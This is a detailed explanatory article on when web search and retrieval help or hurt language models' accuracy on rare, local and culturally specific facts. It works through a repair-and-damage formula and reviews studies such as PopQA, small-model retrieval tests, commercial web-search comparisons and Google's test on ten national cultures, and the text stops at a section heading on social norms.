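# Web search and language models: accuracy on local and little-known facts, and when retrieval harms reasoning

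## What search gives a model and how a gain is counted

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and a trained model can answer many questions without searching. Most commercial models can also use a web-search tool to send queries to a search engine and read the results before answering. Search tends to help when the model never learned a fact or learned it badly, but it takes time, costs money, and occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one.

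### Two sources of an answer

During training, a language model reads text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. When training ends, the model has only these parameters, not a stored copy of the text to look things up in. Parametric knowledge is what the model can recall from its parameters without outside text. Closed-book accuracy measures this knowledge as the share of questions the model answers correctly without search or documents.

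A model can store a fact without being able to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They gave models the passage that leads up to a fact on its Wikipedia page to see whether the models could complete the fact, then asked about the same fact without the passage. The strongest models completed 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer without reasoning first. Wikipedia is a favourable test because its facts are fairly prominent, and Calderon and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other kinds of text. A retrieved page can therefore either supply a fact the model never stored or help it recall one it did, and an accuracy score does not distinguish the two cases.

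The second source is text supplied with the question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages, from the web or a fixed collection, and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. In the simplest version, a separate program fetches passages for every question. With a web-search tool, the model chooses whether to search and what to search for. Neither arrangement changes the model's parameters, so it has the same parametric knowledge the next time someone asks the question. The model also needs that knowledge to make sense of what it reads. If it has never learned a festival's local name, it may pass over the paragraph that describes the festival.

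### One searched answer, step by step

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers building on its Claude models, includes a short worked example about when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born.

The model first has to decide whether to search at all. Anthropic's stated policy is roughly that the model should search when a request depends on something current, changing or outside its training data, and answer directly when the request draws on "stable knowledge" such as established facts. By this rule, the example of Shannon's birth date hardly needed a search. A model may trust a faulty memory and skip the search, or it may search when its memory was right and risk replacing a correct answer with a wrong one from a bad page. Rare facts don't fit neatly into this rule. The year a village founded its shrine is stable, but the model may well have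 no usable record of it.

The model then writes a query, here "claude shannon birth date", often rewording what the user wrote. In an example from Google's documentation for its Gemini models, a user asks "Who won the euro 2024?" and the model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", which rules out the currency. Rewriting can also remove something essential. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) describes a model that had to name the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. It left out the year, searched for "OKF CEO", and answered Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter.

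The search engine then returns a ranked list of pages. Even a good query can fail at this step if the right page is missing from the engine's index or ranks too low, or if an outdated page ranks above it. One model in Kale's collection was asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996. It searched for almost exactly those words, found a 1975 newspaper article about the country's first president, Samora Machel, and gave his name. The president in 1996 was Joaquim Chissano. The article was a distractor, a retrieved text that is on the topic but does not help answer the question.

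The model then reads the results. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every result goes into the context window, the text that the model has in view, and much of it can be irrelevant. Newer versions let the model write a small program that filters the results first, which leaves less to read but may remove a sentence the model needed.

Then the model has to combine the pages with what it already recalls. It may accept a wrong page over a correct memory, or keep an outdated memory despite a correct page. In Kale's example of a failure at this stage, a model was asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place. It found Wikipedia's list of host cities, which includes Paris in 2024, but answered Tokyo. The transcript cannot show whether the model relied on older training text or misread the list.

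The model writes the answer last, usually with citations, though the quoted text may not support the whole claim. In Anthropic's example, the answer is "April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan", with a link to Shannon's Wikipedia page and a quoted excerpt. The excerpt gives the dates of his birth and death but not the town, so a reader has to open the page to check Petoskey.

The middle steps can repeat. Anthropic says a model usually runs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparisons. It charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of the text the model reads. Each new search gives the model a chance to correct an earlier bad query, but it also adds text, some of which will be distractors.

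### Why rare and local facts are hard from both directions

A few subjects fill millions of pages, while most get only a handful. A long-tail fact is a fact about something seldom written about, so it rarely appears in training data. The name comes from the shape of a frequency graph, in which a few very common items are followed by a long, thin stretch of rare ones.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, attributes models' weak storage of rare facts to the training procedure. On average, a fact changes a model's parameters in proportion to how often it occurs in the training text, so a rare fact changes them little, and later text about more common things can overwrite those changes. Training also rewards generic guesses. If a text mentions an obscure person born in eighteenth-century France, "peasant" is a decent guess for what comes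 next, and a model can lower its average error by learning that guess without learning about the person. Names from smaller languages are even harder to learn, because models read text in chunks that suit common English words and break unfamiliar names into long strings of fragments. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), a model's accuracy on a factual question depended on how many related documents its training data contained.

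A culturally specific question is one whose answer depends on the customs, institutions, history or language of one place or community. Only some of these questions are in the long tail, and some long-tail questions are not cultural. The date of Thanksgiving in the United States is culturally specific, but a great many pages give it. The boiling point of triphosgene, a test item in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), is not culturally specific, but few people outside chemistry write about it. Questions about the customs of smaller communities tend to be both culturally specific and in the long tail. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) tested one open model, OLMo-7B, by having it write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model produced more memorized items for cultures that were common in its training data, and none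 for some of the rare ones. A model may also write excellent Thai about mourning customs and get the customs wrong. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls mistaking this kind of fluency for cultural knowledge the "Illusion of Cultural Alignment".

Search cannot supply all these facts, because some are not on the web or not where an engine can find them. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages: programs called crawlers download pages, Google analyses them and stores the results in an index, and the engine matches queries against that index. Not all pages get through every stage. Crawlers find many new pages by following links from pages they already have, so they are less likely to find a site that nobody links to. They cannot read pages behind a login, and they skip pages whose owners block them. Google does not guarantee that it will index a page, even one that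 meets all its requirements. A local history society's newsletter or a members-only forum could easily be missed for one of these reasons, and such places may hold the only written record of a regional custom.

Language makes local facts even harder to find. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, a running survey, English accounted for 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish, in second place, for 6.0%. Ranking also depends on the searcher's language and location, so a search for bicycle repair shops returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong. A model that sends an English query about a town in Java from a server in another country may get pages suited to an English speaker abroad. For this reason, Anthropic's tool lets developers specify an approximate city or country, but they have to set it themselves.

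### Counting the gain

Suppose the same model answers the same questions twice, once closed-book and once with search. Each question lands in one of four groups: wrong and then right, right and then wrong, right both times, or wrong both times. Only the first two change the score. The repair rate, g, is the share of the questions wrong closed-book that the model gets right with search. The damage rate, h, is the share of the questions right closed-book that it gets wrong with search. If p is closed-book accuracy, search repairs (1 − p)g of all questions and damages ph of them, and the difference is the search gain:

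search gain = (1 − p)g − ph

Search changes accuracy by g − p(g + h), where p is the model's closed-book accuracy. This change falls in a straight line as p rises, from a gain of g when the model gets everything wrong closed-book to a loss of h when it gets everything right. Search helps only while p is below g/(g + h).

In an invented example of 1,000 questions, search corrects 30% of the answers the model would otherwise get wrong (g = 0.30) and makes 5% of the right ones wrong (h = 0.05).

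| Closed-book accuracy (p) | Wrong closed-book | Repaired | Right closed-book | Damaged | Accuracy with search | Search gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 600 | 180 | 400 | 20 | 56% | +16 points |
| 0.857 | 143 | 43 | 857 | 43 | 85.7% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 30 | 900 | 45 | 88.5% | −1.5 points |

The search engine is equally good in all three rows, but in the last row the model has few wrong answers for search to correct and many right ones it could spoil. The same tool, working in the same way, can therefore produce a large gain on hard trivia and a small loss on familiar facts. A gain measured on an old model will probably overstate what a newer one gets, because the newer model starts from a higher p.

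Different rates of repair and damage can also produce the same net gain. With g = 0.40 and h = 0.20, the first row would have 240 repairs and 80 damaged answers, again a net gain of 16 points. But the break-even point would be 0.667, and at p = 0.90 the system would lose 14 points instead of 1.5. Predicting how search will do on a different set of questions requires both rates, and even then the prediction is shaky, because g and h are averages over the particular questions the model got wrong or right.

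Little has been written about long-tail facts, so p and g are probably both low. A low p leaves many wrong answers for search to correct, but search often finds nothing useful, which keeps g low. If g were 0.10 instead of 0.30, the first row's gain would shrink from 16 points to 4, even though the model would get just as many questions wrong without search.

This method counts an abstention, where the model declines to answer or says it doesn't know, as a miss, so a model's score doesn't fall when it replaces an honest "I don't know" with a confident error. Some answers also change by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts without search. A fair test has to allow for that.

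### Missing facts and missing derivations

The formula counts all wrong closed-book answers the same way, but their causes can be quite different. A model that cannot give the boiling point of triphosgene lacks a fact that it could find in one line of a web page. But to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13, the model has to work through a derivation. By a theorem found in every introductory number theory text, 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1, so 7¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 7⁴ (2,401), and that remainder is 9. A search will probably return either the theorem, which the model could almost certainly recall already, or a worked example with different numbers and a different answer.

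There is less reason to expect a high repair rate on questions of the second kind. A page can still help if it contains a method the model had not learned, though the model was then missing a fact after all. Otherwise, a repair mostly means that the second attempt went better. The retrieved text can also do harm by filling the prompt with near-matches that mislead the reasoning. If the repair rate g falls to the harm rate h, break-even falls to 0.5, and search lowers the score of any model that answers more than half the questions correctly without it.

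Many questions require both finding facts and reasoning about them. One in the tests by Cheng and colleagues asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, each identified only by his bouts or the Games he competed in. Search can supply the years, but the model still has to work out who the boxers are and add the years. Experimenters can separate the two difficulties with oracle retrieval, a test condition in which they give the model a passage known to contain the answer. If the model still fails, finding the page was not its only difficulty.

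Test designers also cannot always tell in advance which questions need search. Cheng and colleagues point out that a question is certain to need search only if the information is absent from the model's training data and present in the search results, and training data differ from one model to the next. One model may not know the boxers' birth years, while another may recall all three but add them incorrectly.

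## Rare facts and familiar facts: PopQA and two later studies

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) tested language models with and without retrieved text on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that they ranked by how well known the subjects are. Their main finding was that retrieval helped with obscure subjects and could hurt with famous ones. They posted the paper in December 2022 and the models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. Two later studies, one of small models and one of commercial models with web search, differ on how much harm to expect.

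### How PopQA measures rarity

Mallen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the film *Black*, "director", and Sanjay Leela Bhansali. They chose 16 kinds of relation, including occupation, place of birth, genre and father, and wrote a question template for each by hand, such as "Who was the director of [film title]?" An answer counts as correct if any part of it exactly matches any answer Wikidata lists.

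PopQA measures a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia page. Page views are a rough substitute for counting how often the subject occurs in a model's training text. That count takes enormous computation, and OpenAI had not released the training text of GPT-3, the strongest model tested. Page views change over time, and a subject can have a lot written about it but few readers.

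Almost all subjects drawn at random from Wikidata would have been obscure, so the researchers drew well-known ones more often. Their sampling rule also drops any subject whose name never occurs in an 800-megabyte sample of web text. PopQA therefore leaves out the most obscure subjects, and a model's average score depends on the mix of well-known and obscure subjects the researchers chose.

They first tested ten models without retrieval, the smallest with 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-3 answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and the open model GPT-Neo 20B answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the scores were closer, at 15% for a 6-billion-parameter model, 16% for GPT-Neo 20B and 19% for GPT-3. Nearly all of the larger models' advantage came from questions about better-known subjects.

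Even 19% probably overstates what GPT-3 recalled about obscure subjects, because some answers are easy to guess. A model can often guess a person's nationality from the name, and it will be right fairly often if it answers "red" to every question about colour. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in and hardly varied with popularity, but it rose with page views on questions about film directors, where a guess seldom works.

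### What one retrieved paragraph did

The researchers then asked the questions again, adding to each prompt the paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that a retrieval program ranked as the best match. Small models gained the most. GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) with a retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 without one. GPT-3 gained 7 points with Contriever, the better of the two retrieval programs.

The 7-point gain is the difference between the 17% of questions where retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer and the 10% where it made a right answer wrong. GPT-3 was right both with and without retrieval on 24% of the questions, and wrong both times on 49%. Retrieval therefore corrected about 26% of the answers GPT-3 got wrong alone (17 of every 66) and spoiled about 29% of those it got right (10 of every 34).

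Mallen and colleagues also checked how often the retrieved paragraph contained an accepted answer. It did so for 42% of all questions, but for 88% of the repaired ones and only 14% of the damaged ones. With these shares one can work out roughly how GPT-3 did with good and bad paragraphs, per 100 questions:

| GPT-3 without retrieval | Paragraph contained the answer? | Questions | Changed by retrieval |
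|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | 20 | 15 repaired (74%) |
| Wrong | No | 46 | 2 repaired (4%) |
| Right | Yes | 21 | 1 damaged (7%) |
| Right | No | 13 | 9 damaged (68%) |

GPT-3 lost about two-thirds of its correct answers when the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer, but kept nearly all of them when the paragraph contained it. Almost all the harm to this model therefore came from bad retrieval, and it had little ability to ignore a bad paragraph.

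The usual cause was a mix-up of names. Asked who directed *Black*, GPT-3 correctly named Bhansali without retrieval. When the retrieval program found a biography of the American director Noel Black, GPT-3 gave his name instead. It also correctly identified Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter until it received an article about a mathematician of the same name.

Some of the gains and losses from retrieval come from how answers are scored. When asked who produced *The Faculty*, GPT-3 without retrieval named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez, which counted as correct because Wikidata lists Rodriguez. With retrieval it named only Avellan, which counted as wrong. In another case, GPT-3 corrected its answer about which country Pierre, a city in South Dakota, is in after reading about a basketball player with the surname Pierre who had gone to college in Missouri.

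### Retrieving only for obscure subjects

Based on how often retrieval corrected GPT-3's wrong answers on PopQA and how often it made right answers wrong, retrieval should help on average only where GPT-3's closed-book accuracy is below about 47%. Its overall accuracy was below this, but on popular subjects it did as well or better without retrieval.

Mallen and colleagues turned this into a rule called Adaptive Retrieval. If the subject's page views are under a threshold, the system retrieves a paragraph, and otherwise the model answers alone. They set a separate threshold for each kind of relation, choosing the values that gave the highest accuracy on three-quarters of the questions and testing them on the rest. They averaged the results over 100 random splits. The best version reached 46.5% with GPT-3, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. That version also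 used paragraphs that GPT-3 wrote itself, so the gain did not come from retrieval alone.

With BM25, a program that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, the rule had GPT-3 use retrieval for only 40% of the questions and cut the cost of using the model by about half. Models under 10 billion parameters retrieved for almost every question and gained little from the rule, because their own recall was rarely more reliable than a retrieved paragraph.

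The rule is harder to apply outside PopQA. The researchers knew each question's subject and relation because they had built the question from them. A system answering ordinary users would have to work out which Michael Shelley someone means before it could look up his page views, and identifying the right person is also where retrieval went wrong. On a second set of questions, nearly all about obscure subjects, the rule cut the cost by 15% and was as accurate as retrieving for every question.

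### Small models with good and bad passages

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested five models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a phone. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The study compared no retrieval, BM25, dense retrieval (which matches numerical representations of meaning instead of words) and oracle retrieval.

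Pandey labelled a question "known" to a model if the model answered it correctly without retrieval, and "unknown" otherwise. The repair rate is the accuracy on unknown questions after retrieval, and the damage rate is the loss of accuracy on known questions. The table shows the search-gain formula applied to the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The gain is in points, and all other figures are percentages.

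| Model and retrieval | Closed-book accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even | Search gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, dense | 9.0 | 4.6 | 64.0 | 6.7 | −1.6 |
| 1.5B, oracle | 9.0 | 10.0 | 57.0 | 14.9 | +4.0 |
| 3B, dense | 13.6 | 6.2 | 53.6 | 10.4 | −1.9 |
| 3B, oracle | 13.6 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 21.9 | +4.9 |
| 7B, dense | 18.5 | 8.0 | 51.2 | 13.5 | −2.9 |
| 7B, oracle | 18.5 | 14.6 | 41.6 | 26.0 | +4.2 |

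For the 7B model with dense retrieval, the formula gives (0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2), or 6.5 points gained and 9.5 lost. Retrieval lowered accuracy even though the model knew less than a fifth of the answers without it. Larger models used the passages better, which raised the break-even point, but their closed-book accuracy rose slightly faster. Even oracle retrieval added only 4 or 5 points, because with the answer in the retrieved text, the 7B model still failed on 85% of the questions it hadn't known and lost two-fifths of the answers it had.

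The smallest model, with 0.36 billion parameters, answered only 11 questions correctly without retrieval. With retrieval, it got all 11 wrong and corrected none of its earlier errors. On a shorter test of 200 questions, the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 24.0% without retrieval to 17.5% with dense retrieval.

Pandey sorted 2,588 of the failures with oracle passages into types. In 61% of the 7B model's failures, its answer had nothing to do with the passage. In another 24%, it declined to answer, often saying that the passage did not contain the information. The standard prompt might explain some of this, because it told models to answer from the provided context. Pandey therefore tried a prompt that let the 3B model fall back on its own knowledge. In a 200-question pilot, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%, compared with 19.5% without retrieval.

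### Weak points in the small-model test

The passages were a sample of 500,000 from English Wikipedia, each 100 words long. This was about 2% of the encyclopedia and did not contain most of the answers. Pandey reports that the top five dense results contained an answer for 16.3% of questions, but this average includes a set of PopQA questions that the main test left out. On the two sets that the main test used, the figure was about 24.5%, so a model with dense retrieval was reading only distractors about three times out of four. Mallen and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia and found the answer in a single paragraph 42% of the time. A repair rate of 8% is probably close to the worst case for a model of this size.

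Pandey dropped all 500 PopQA questions because the sample contained no answers to them. The study therefore doesn't test long-tail facts, where retrieval ought to matter most.

The oracle condition also gave the models less help than its name suggests. Pandey chose oracle passages by searching a 2% sample of Wikipedia for the answer as a string of text. The search found a passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions, although the best retrieval program had an answer among its top 20 passages only about a third of the time. Many of those 756 passages probably mention the answer by coincidence. For example, a passage about Danish football contains the word "Denmark" but won't tell a model which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. Pandey acknowledges the problem and found that removing the lowest-scoring 15% of the passages changed accuracy by at most a point, but that would rule out the problem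 only if all the coincidental matches were in that 15%.

The study scored answers by exact match, a much stricter rule than PopQA's. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, one model replied that according to the context it was constructed between 1887 and 1889 for the World's Fair. This counted as wrong because the expected answer was "1889". Accepting such answers would raise the 7B model's repair rate with oracle passages from 14.6% to about 21%. Retrieval also seems to make answers wordier in this way, so some of the "damaged" answers may have been correct but longer.

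Pandey's method labels each question known or unknown from a single attempt. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. On its first attempt it gets about 50 right, and the method labels these known. On a second attempt, with no retrieval and nothing else changed, it would get about 25 of those wrong and about 25 of the others right. Comparing the two attempts would give damage and repair rates of about 50% from chance alone. The net change is more reliable because it is the difference between two accuracies and does not depend on the labels. The loss of about 3 points is therefore better supported than the 51.2% figure, although both depend on the small corpus and the strict scoring.

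### Look It Up: four commercial models

Kale tested two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in November 2025, and a later version of the paper adds GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered 783 questions twice, once with search disabled and once allowed up to two live web searches with its developer's search tool. The questions ask about fixed facts tied to a particular time, such as who ran a company in 2021. All the facts date from before May 2024, so the models could have learned them in training.

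Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6% for GPT-5-mini and from 41.4% to 74.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It rose from about 75% to 90.7% for GPT-5 and from about 73% to 86.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller models gained more than 30 points and the larger ones about 15, which fits the formula.

Kale also counted how individual answers changed, using only the questions where a model searched. The two rates in the last columns are calculated from these counts.

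| Model | Right both times | Repaired | Damaged | Wrong both times | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 218 | 246 | 26 | 117 | 68% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 210 | 295 | 33 | 143 | 67% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 215 | 309 | 22 | 109 | 74% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 202 | 262 | 28 | 110 | 70% | 12% |

Kale concludes that search rarely causes errors. It introduced errors on only 3% to 5% of the questions where a model searched, or 9% to 14% of those the model had answered correctly beforehand. The second share is still far below the 51.2% in the small-model study. Each model corrected roughly eight to fourteen answers for every one it made wrong.

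Not all of these counts can be right. GPT-5's overall score without search implies about 192 wrong answers, but the table has 418 (309 repaired and 109 wrong both times). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding numbers are 211 and 372. GPT-5-mini's discrepancy is smaller, but the 176 questions on which it didn't search are too few to bring its total up to 84.6%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's counts agree with its overall scores. Its 295 repairs minus 33 damaged answers is 33.5% of 783, and its accuracy rose by 33.3 points. Haiku's rates are therefore the ones to rely on, and the rates for the two larger models are best ignored until someone explains the discrepancy.

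The choice of questions favoured search. Kale checked each question by hand and kept only those whose answer appeared in the first one or two Google results. This was a sensible way to ensure that failures were the model's fault, but it means the 67% repair rate applies to facts that are easy to find. Wrong answers about obscure facts would be harder to repair, and the search results would contain more distractors.

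Kale also found that accuracy fell with each search a model made. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 89.1% of questions without a search, 84.3% after one and 52.2% after two. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary searching can do harm. But models tend to search more when a question is hard for them, so the same drop could appear even if every search helped.

### Why model size changes the balance

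The break-even point was 13.5% for the 7B model with dense retrieval, about 47% for GPT-3 with one paragraph and about 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 with web search. Part of the difference comes from how well the models use the text they are given. When the paragraph contained the answer, GPT-3 corrected around 74% of its wrong answers. The 7B model corrected 14.6% with oracle passages, or 21% with more lenient scoring.

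Size alone does not explain that gap. In the PopQA tests, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and a retrieved paragraph did about as well as GPT-3 without retrieval, whereas Pandey's newer 1.5B model lost accuracy with retrieved passages. Mallen and colleagues gave the small models 15 worked examples in each prompt, searched all of Wikipedia and accepted any reply that contained the answer. Pandey's models had none of these advantages. Pandey concludes that the bottleneck for small models is using the text they retrieve, and the study does show that they use it badly under ordinary instructions. The older PopQA result suggests that worked examples and a better corpus would recover much of the lost accuracy.

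A model's resistance to bad text also matters. GPT-3 lost about two-thirds of its correct answers when the paragraph lacked the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 14% of its correct answers over all searches, good and bad. Some of that improvement must come from the setting, because Haiku wrote its own queries, saw results from the whole web and could search a second time. Kale did not give the models a fixed bad page, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the search engine.

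Kale's annotators sorted 150 of Haiku's wrong answers and traced 58% to a poor query, 28% to poor sources and 15% to the model misusing a page that had the answer. Pandey's 7B model, by contrast, mainly had trouble after retrieval, when the answer was already in the prompt.

Parametric knowledge may also help a model read search results. Calderon and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model family, failed to store 85% of the facts they tested, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. They also reversed questions, for instance asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig. Models often could not produce the answer to the reversed question, but in a multiple-choice version they did as well as on the original. A model that has stored a fact can apparently recognise it among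 several options. If the same holds for search results, a large model has stored facts to check a page against, while a small one often has only the page. None of these studies tested this directly.

### What the strongest models now recall without search

PopQA's finding that model size barely helped with rare facts no longer holds for the best models. Calderon and colleagues used the same measure of rarity, Wikipedia page views, and compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. When it had to answer at once, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting it reason first added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. These rates are high for a strict test, which counted a fact as recalled only if the model correctly answered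 four differently worded questions about it. Even with reasoning, a gap of 12.5 points remains between rare and popular facts.

Cheng and colleagues designed FACTS Parametric as a harder closed-book test. They started from questions that many people ask, selected those on the least common topics and kept only the questions that five strong open models all got wrong. Human annotators confirmed that Wikipedia supports each of the 2,104 answers. One question asks who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.2%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 31%. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0%, mostly because it abstained on two-thirds of the questions. The test may favour Google's models a little, because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the replies and drafted the answers that the annotators checked.

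Cheng and colleagues also have a search test, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% and GPT-5 mini 67.9%. GPT-5 mini's score is 52 points higher than its score on the test without search, but that difference doesn't measure the gain from search. The two tests use different questions, and the researchers removed from the search test every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. They report one comparison on the same questions, in which an earlier Gemini model answered two-step questions about obscure subjects and scored 30% without search and 38% with it.

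*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is another closed-book test, covering facts that specialists look up. The researchers generated its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and engineering. One asks for the heating value of a short ton of coal coke in millions of British thermal units (24.8). Models are told to abstain unless they are confident. Besides accuracy, the test has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a model that always guesses can score below zero. At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%.

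Accuracy has risen quickly since then. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the test, measured 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, the highest to that point. It then removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 79% with a net score of 67, which implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and abstains or gives a partial answer on the other 9%. Size still seems to matter, since Artificial Analysis has found a strong relationship between accuracy and parameter count among models with public weights.

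If search repaired and damaged answers at the rates Claude Haiku 4.5 showed in Kale's test, it would add about 36 points to a model with 39% closed-book accuracy and about 3 points to one with 79%. Those rates come from other questions and a weaker model. A stronger model probably writes better queries and is harder to mislead, so the real gain at 79% could be larger, up to a maximum of 21 points. Every question in that test, including the coal question, also has an authoritative source. A model may do much worse on local customs that few people have written down.

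## Google's test of search on ten national cultures

In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Google researchers Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested whether outside text helps language models with the everyday life and manners of ten countries. Web search raised scores on multiple-choice questions about facts and norms. But it also made the model much more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype, and raters from the ten countries saw no improvement in the model's stories.

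### A collection of cultural facts and a search engine

The researchers supplied outside text in two ways. The first was a collection of about 468,000 short texts that they built from four existing sources. Just over half are summaries of Wikipedia articles about cultures. Another 199,000 are one-line statements that a dish, landmark or art form belongs to a particular country. About 23,000 describe how people behave in particular situations, according to posts on TikTok and Reddit. The remaining 6,871 are stereotypes, such as "One stereotype of Japanese is conventional."

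For each question, a program picked the five texts closest to it in meaning. In the basic version, the model received all five. In the selective version, the same model first judged whether each text was relevant, then received only those it accepted. The researchers ran both versions on three small models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the open model OLMo 2 7B.

The other method searched the whole web instead of the collection. The researchers sent each question to a Google service that writes a query, runs it on Google's search engine and adds text from the results to the prompt. The service worked only with Gemini, so all the study's findings about search come from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that Google has since replaced. The service also handles the query, the pages and the prompt in one step, so any of them could cause a change in the model's answers.

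### Everyday life: the BLEnD questions

About 34,000 of the questions came from *BLEnD*, a test of everyday knowledge by Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024). Native speakers wrote 500 question templates about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as what people commonly give preschool children as a snack. Five people from each of 16 countries or regions then answered for the place they came from. The most common answer in each place became the correct option, and the wrong options came from answers people gave elsewhere.

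A correct answer on BLEnD is therefore the most popular one among five people. It received 3.16 of the five votes on average, and two could be enough. The test also has fewer distinct questions than its size suggests. The 500 templates and ten countries allow at most 5,000, and the remaining items repeat these questions with other wrong options. For example, the 92 templates about holidays produced 2,135 items for Iran alone. Myung and colleagues list only 23,671 multiple-choice items for the ten countries, and it is unclear how the Google team arrived at 34,000.

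One question is about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, with the options "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. The expected answer is "coffee", meaning the football club Ethiopian Coffee. Without search, Gemini chose Real Madrid, probably because that name is so common in its training text. The web has pages about Ethiopian Coffee, and Gemini answered correctly with search.

Some versions of the collection also led to the right answer, although none of the retrieved texts mentioned the club. The selective version kept only one, a general text about sport in Ethiopia. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that it reminded the model to avoid teams from other countries. Because a model can do well on BLEnD by ruling out foreign options, such as the Korean baseball team LG Twins and the Iranian football club Persepolis, a higher score does not always mean that the model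 found the fact.

On all the questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% without help, 62.9% with the best version of the collection and 74.2% with search. Given the 13.9-point gain, search must have corrected at least 35% of Gemini's wrong answers, and more if it also made some right answers wrong.

The gain over all ten countries was much smaller. The researchers show the overall accuracies only in a chart, but they also report a paired t-test, which compares two sets of answers question by question. If n is the number of questions, d the change in accuracy, and c the share of questions on which the model went from wrong to right or from right to wrong, then

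t = d√n / √(c − d²)

The t-statistic for Gemini with search versus without it was 6.49. That corresponds to a gain of about 1.1 percentage points if search changed the outcome on 10% of the 34,000 questions, about 1.9 points if it changed 30%, and 3.5 points in the impossible case where it changed every outcome. The result is highly statistically significant only because there are so many questions, and the repeated templates make it look more certain than it is.

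Ethiopia accounts for about 12% of the items that Myung and colleagues list for these countries, so a gain of 13.9 points there would add about 1.7 points to the overall score. The other nine countries together therefore gained almost nothing from search, and some may have lost points. This is a rough estimate, because the 34,000 questions may have a different mix of countries. But it fits the search-gain formula if Gemini already knew British and American habits well.

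### Why the collection helped so little

Averaged over the three models, the best version of the collection reached 80.5% on BLEnD, which was not significantly better than no help (p = 0.09). The main reason was that the collection covered the tested countries poorly. Its 199,000 statements about dishes, landmarks and art forms concern eight countries, of which only the United States was among the ten in the test. The United States was also the subject of about 19% of the Wikipedia summaries and 25% of the descriptions of behaviour. *CORAL* (2026), which proposes a retrieval method for cultural questions, similarly argues that rewriting or translating the query cannot help if the local evidence is missing or if texts from globally dominant sources crowd it out.

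The relevance check mattered most for OLMo, the open model. OLMo did equally well with checked texts and with no texts, but worse when it received all five texts unchecked. GPT-4o mini was better at ignoring irrelevant text. It got its best BLEnD result with unchecked texts, slightly outscoring Gemini with search (p = 0.002).

### Social norms: the NormAd stories

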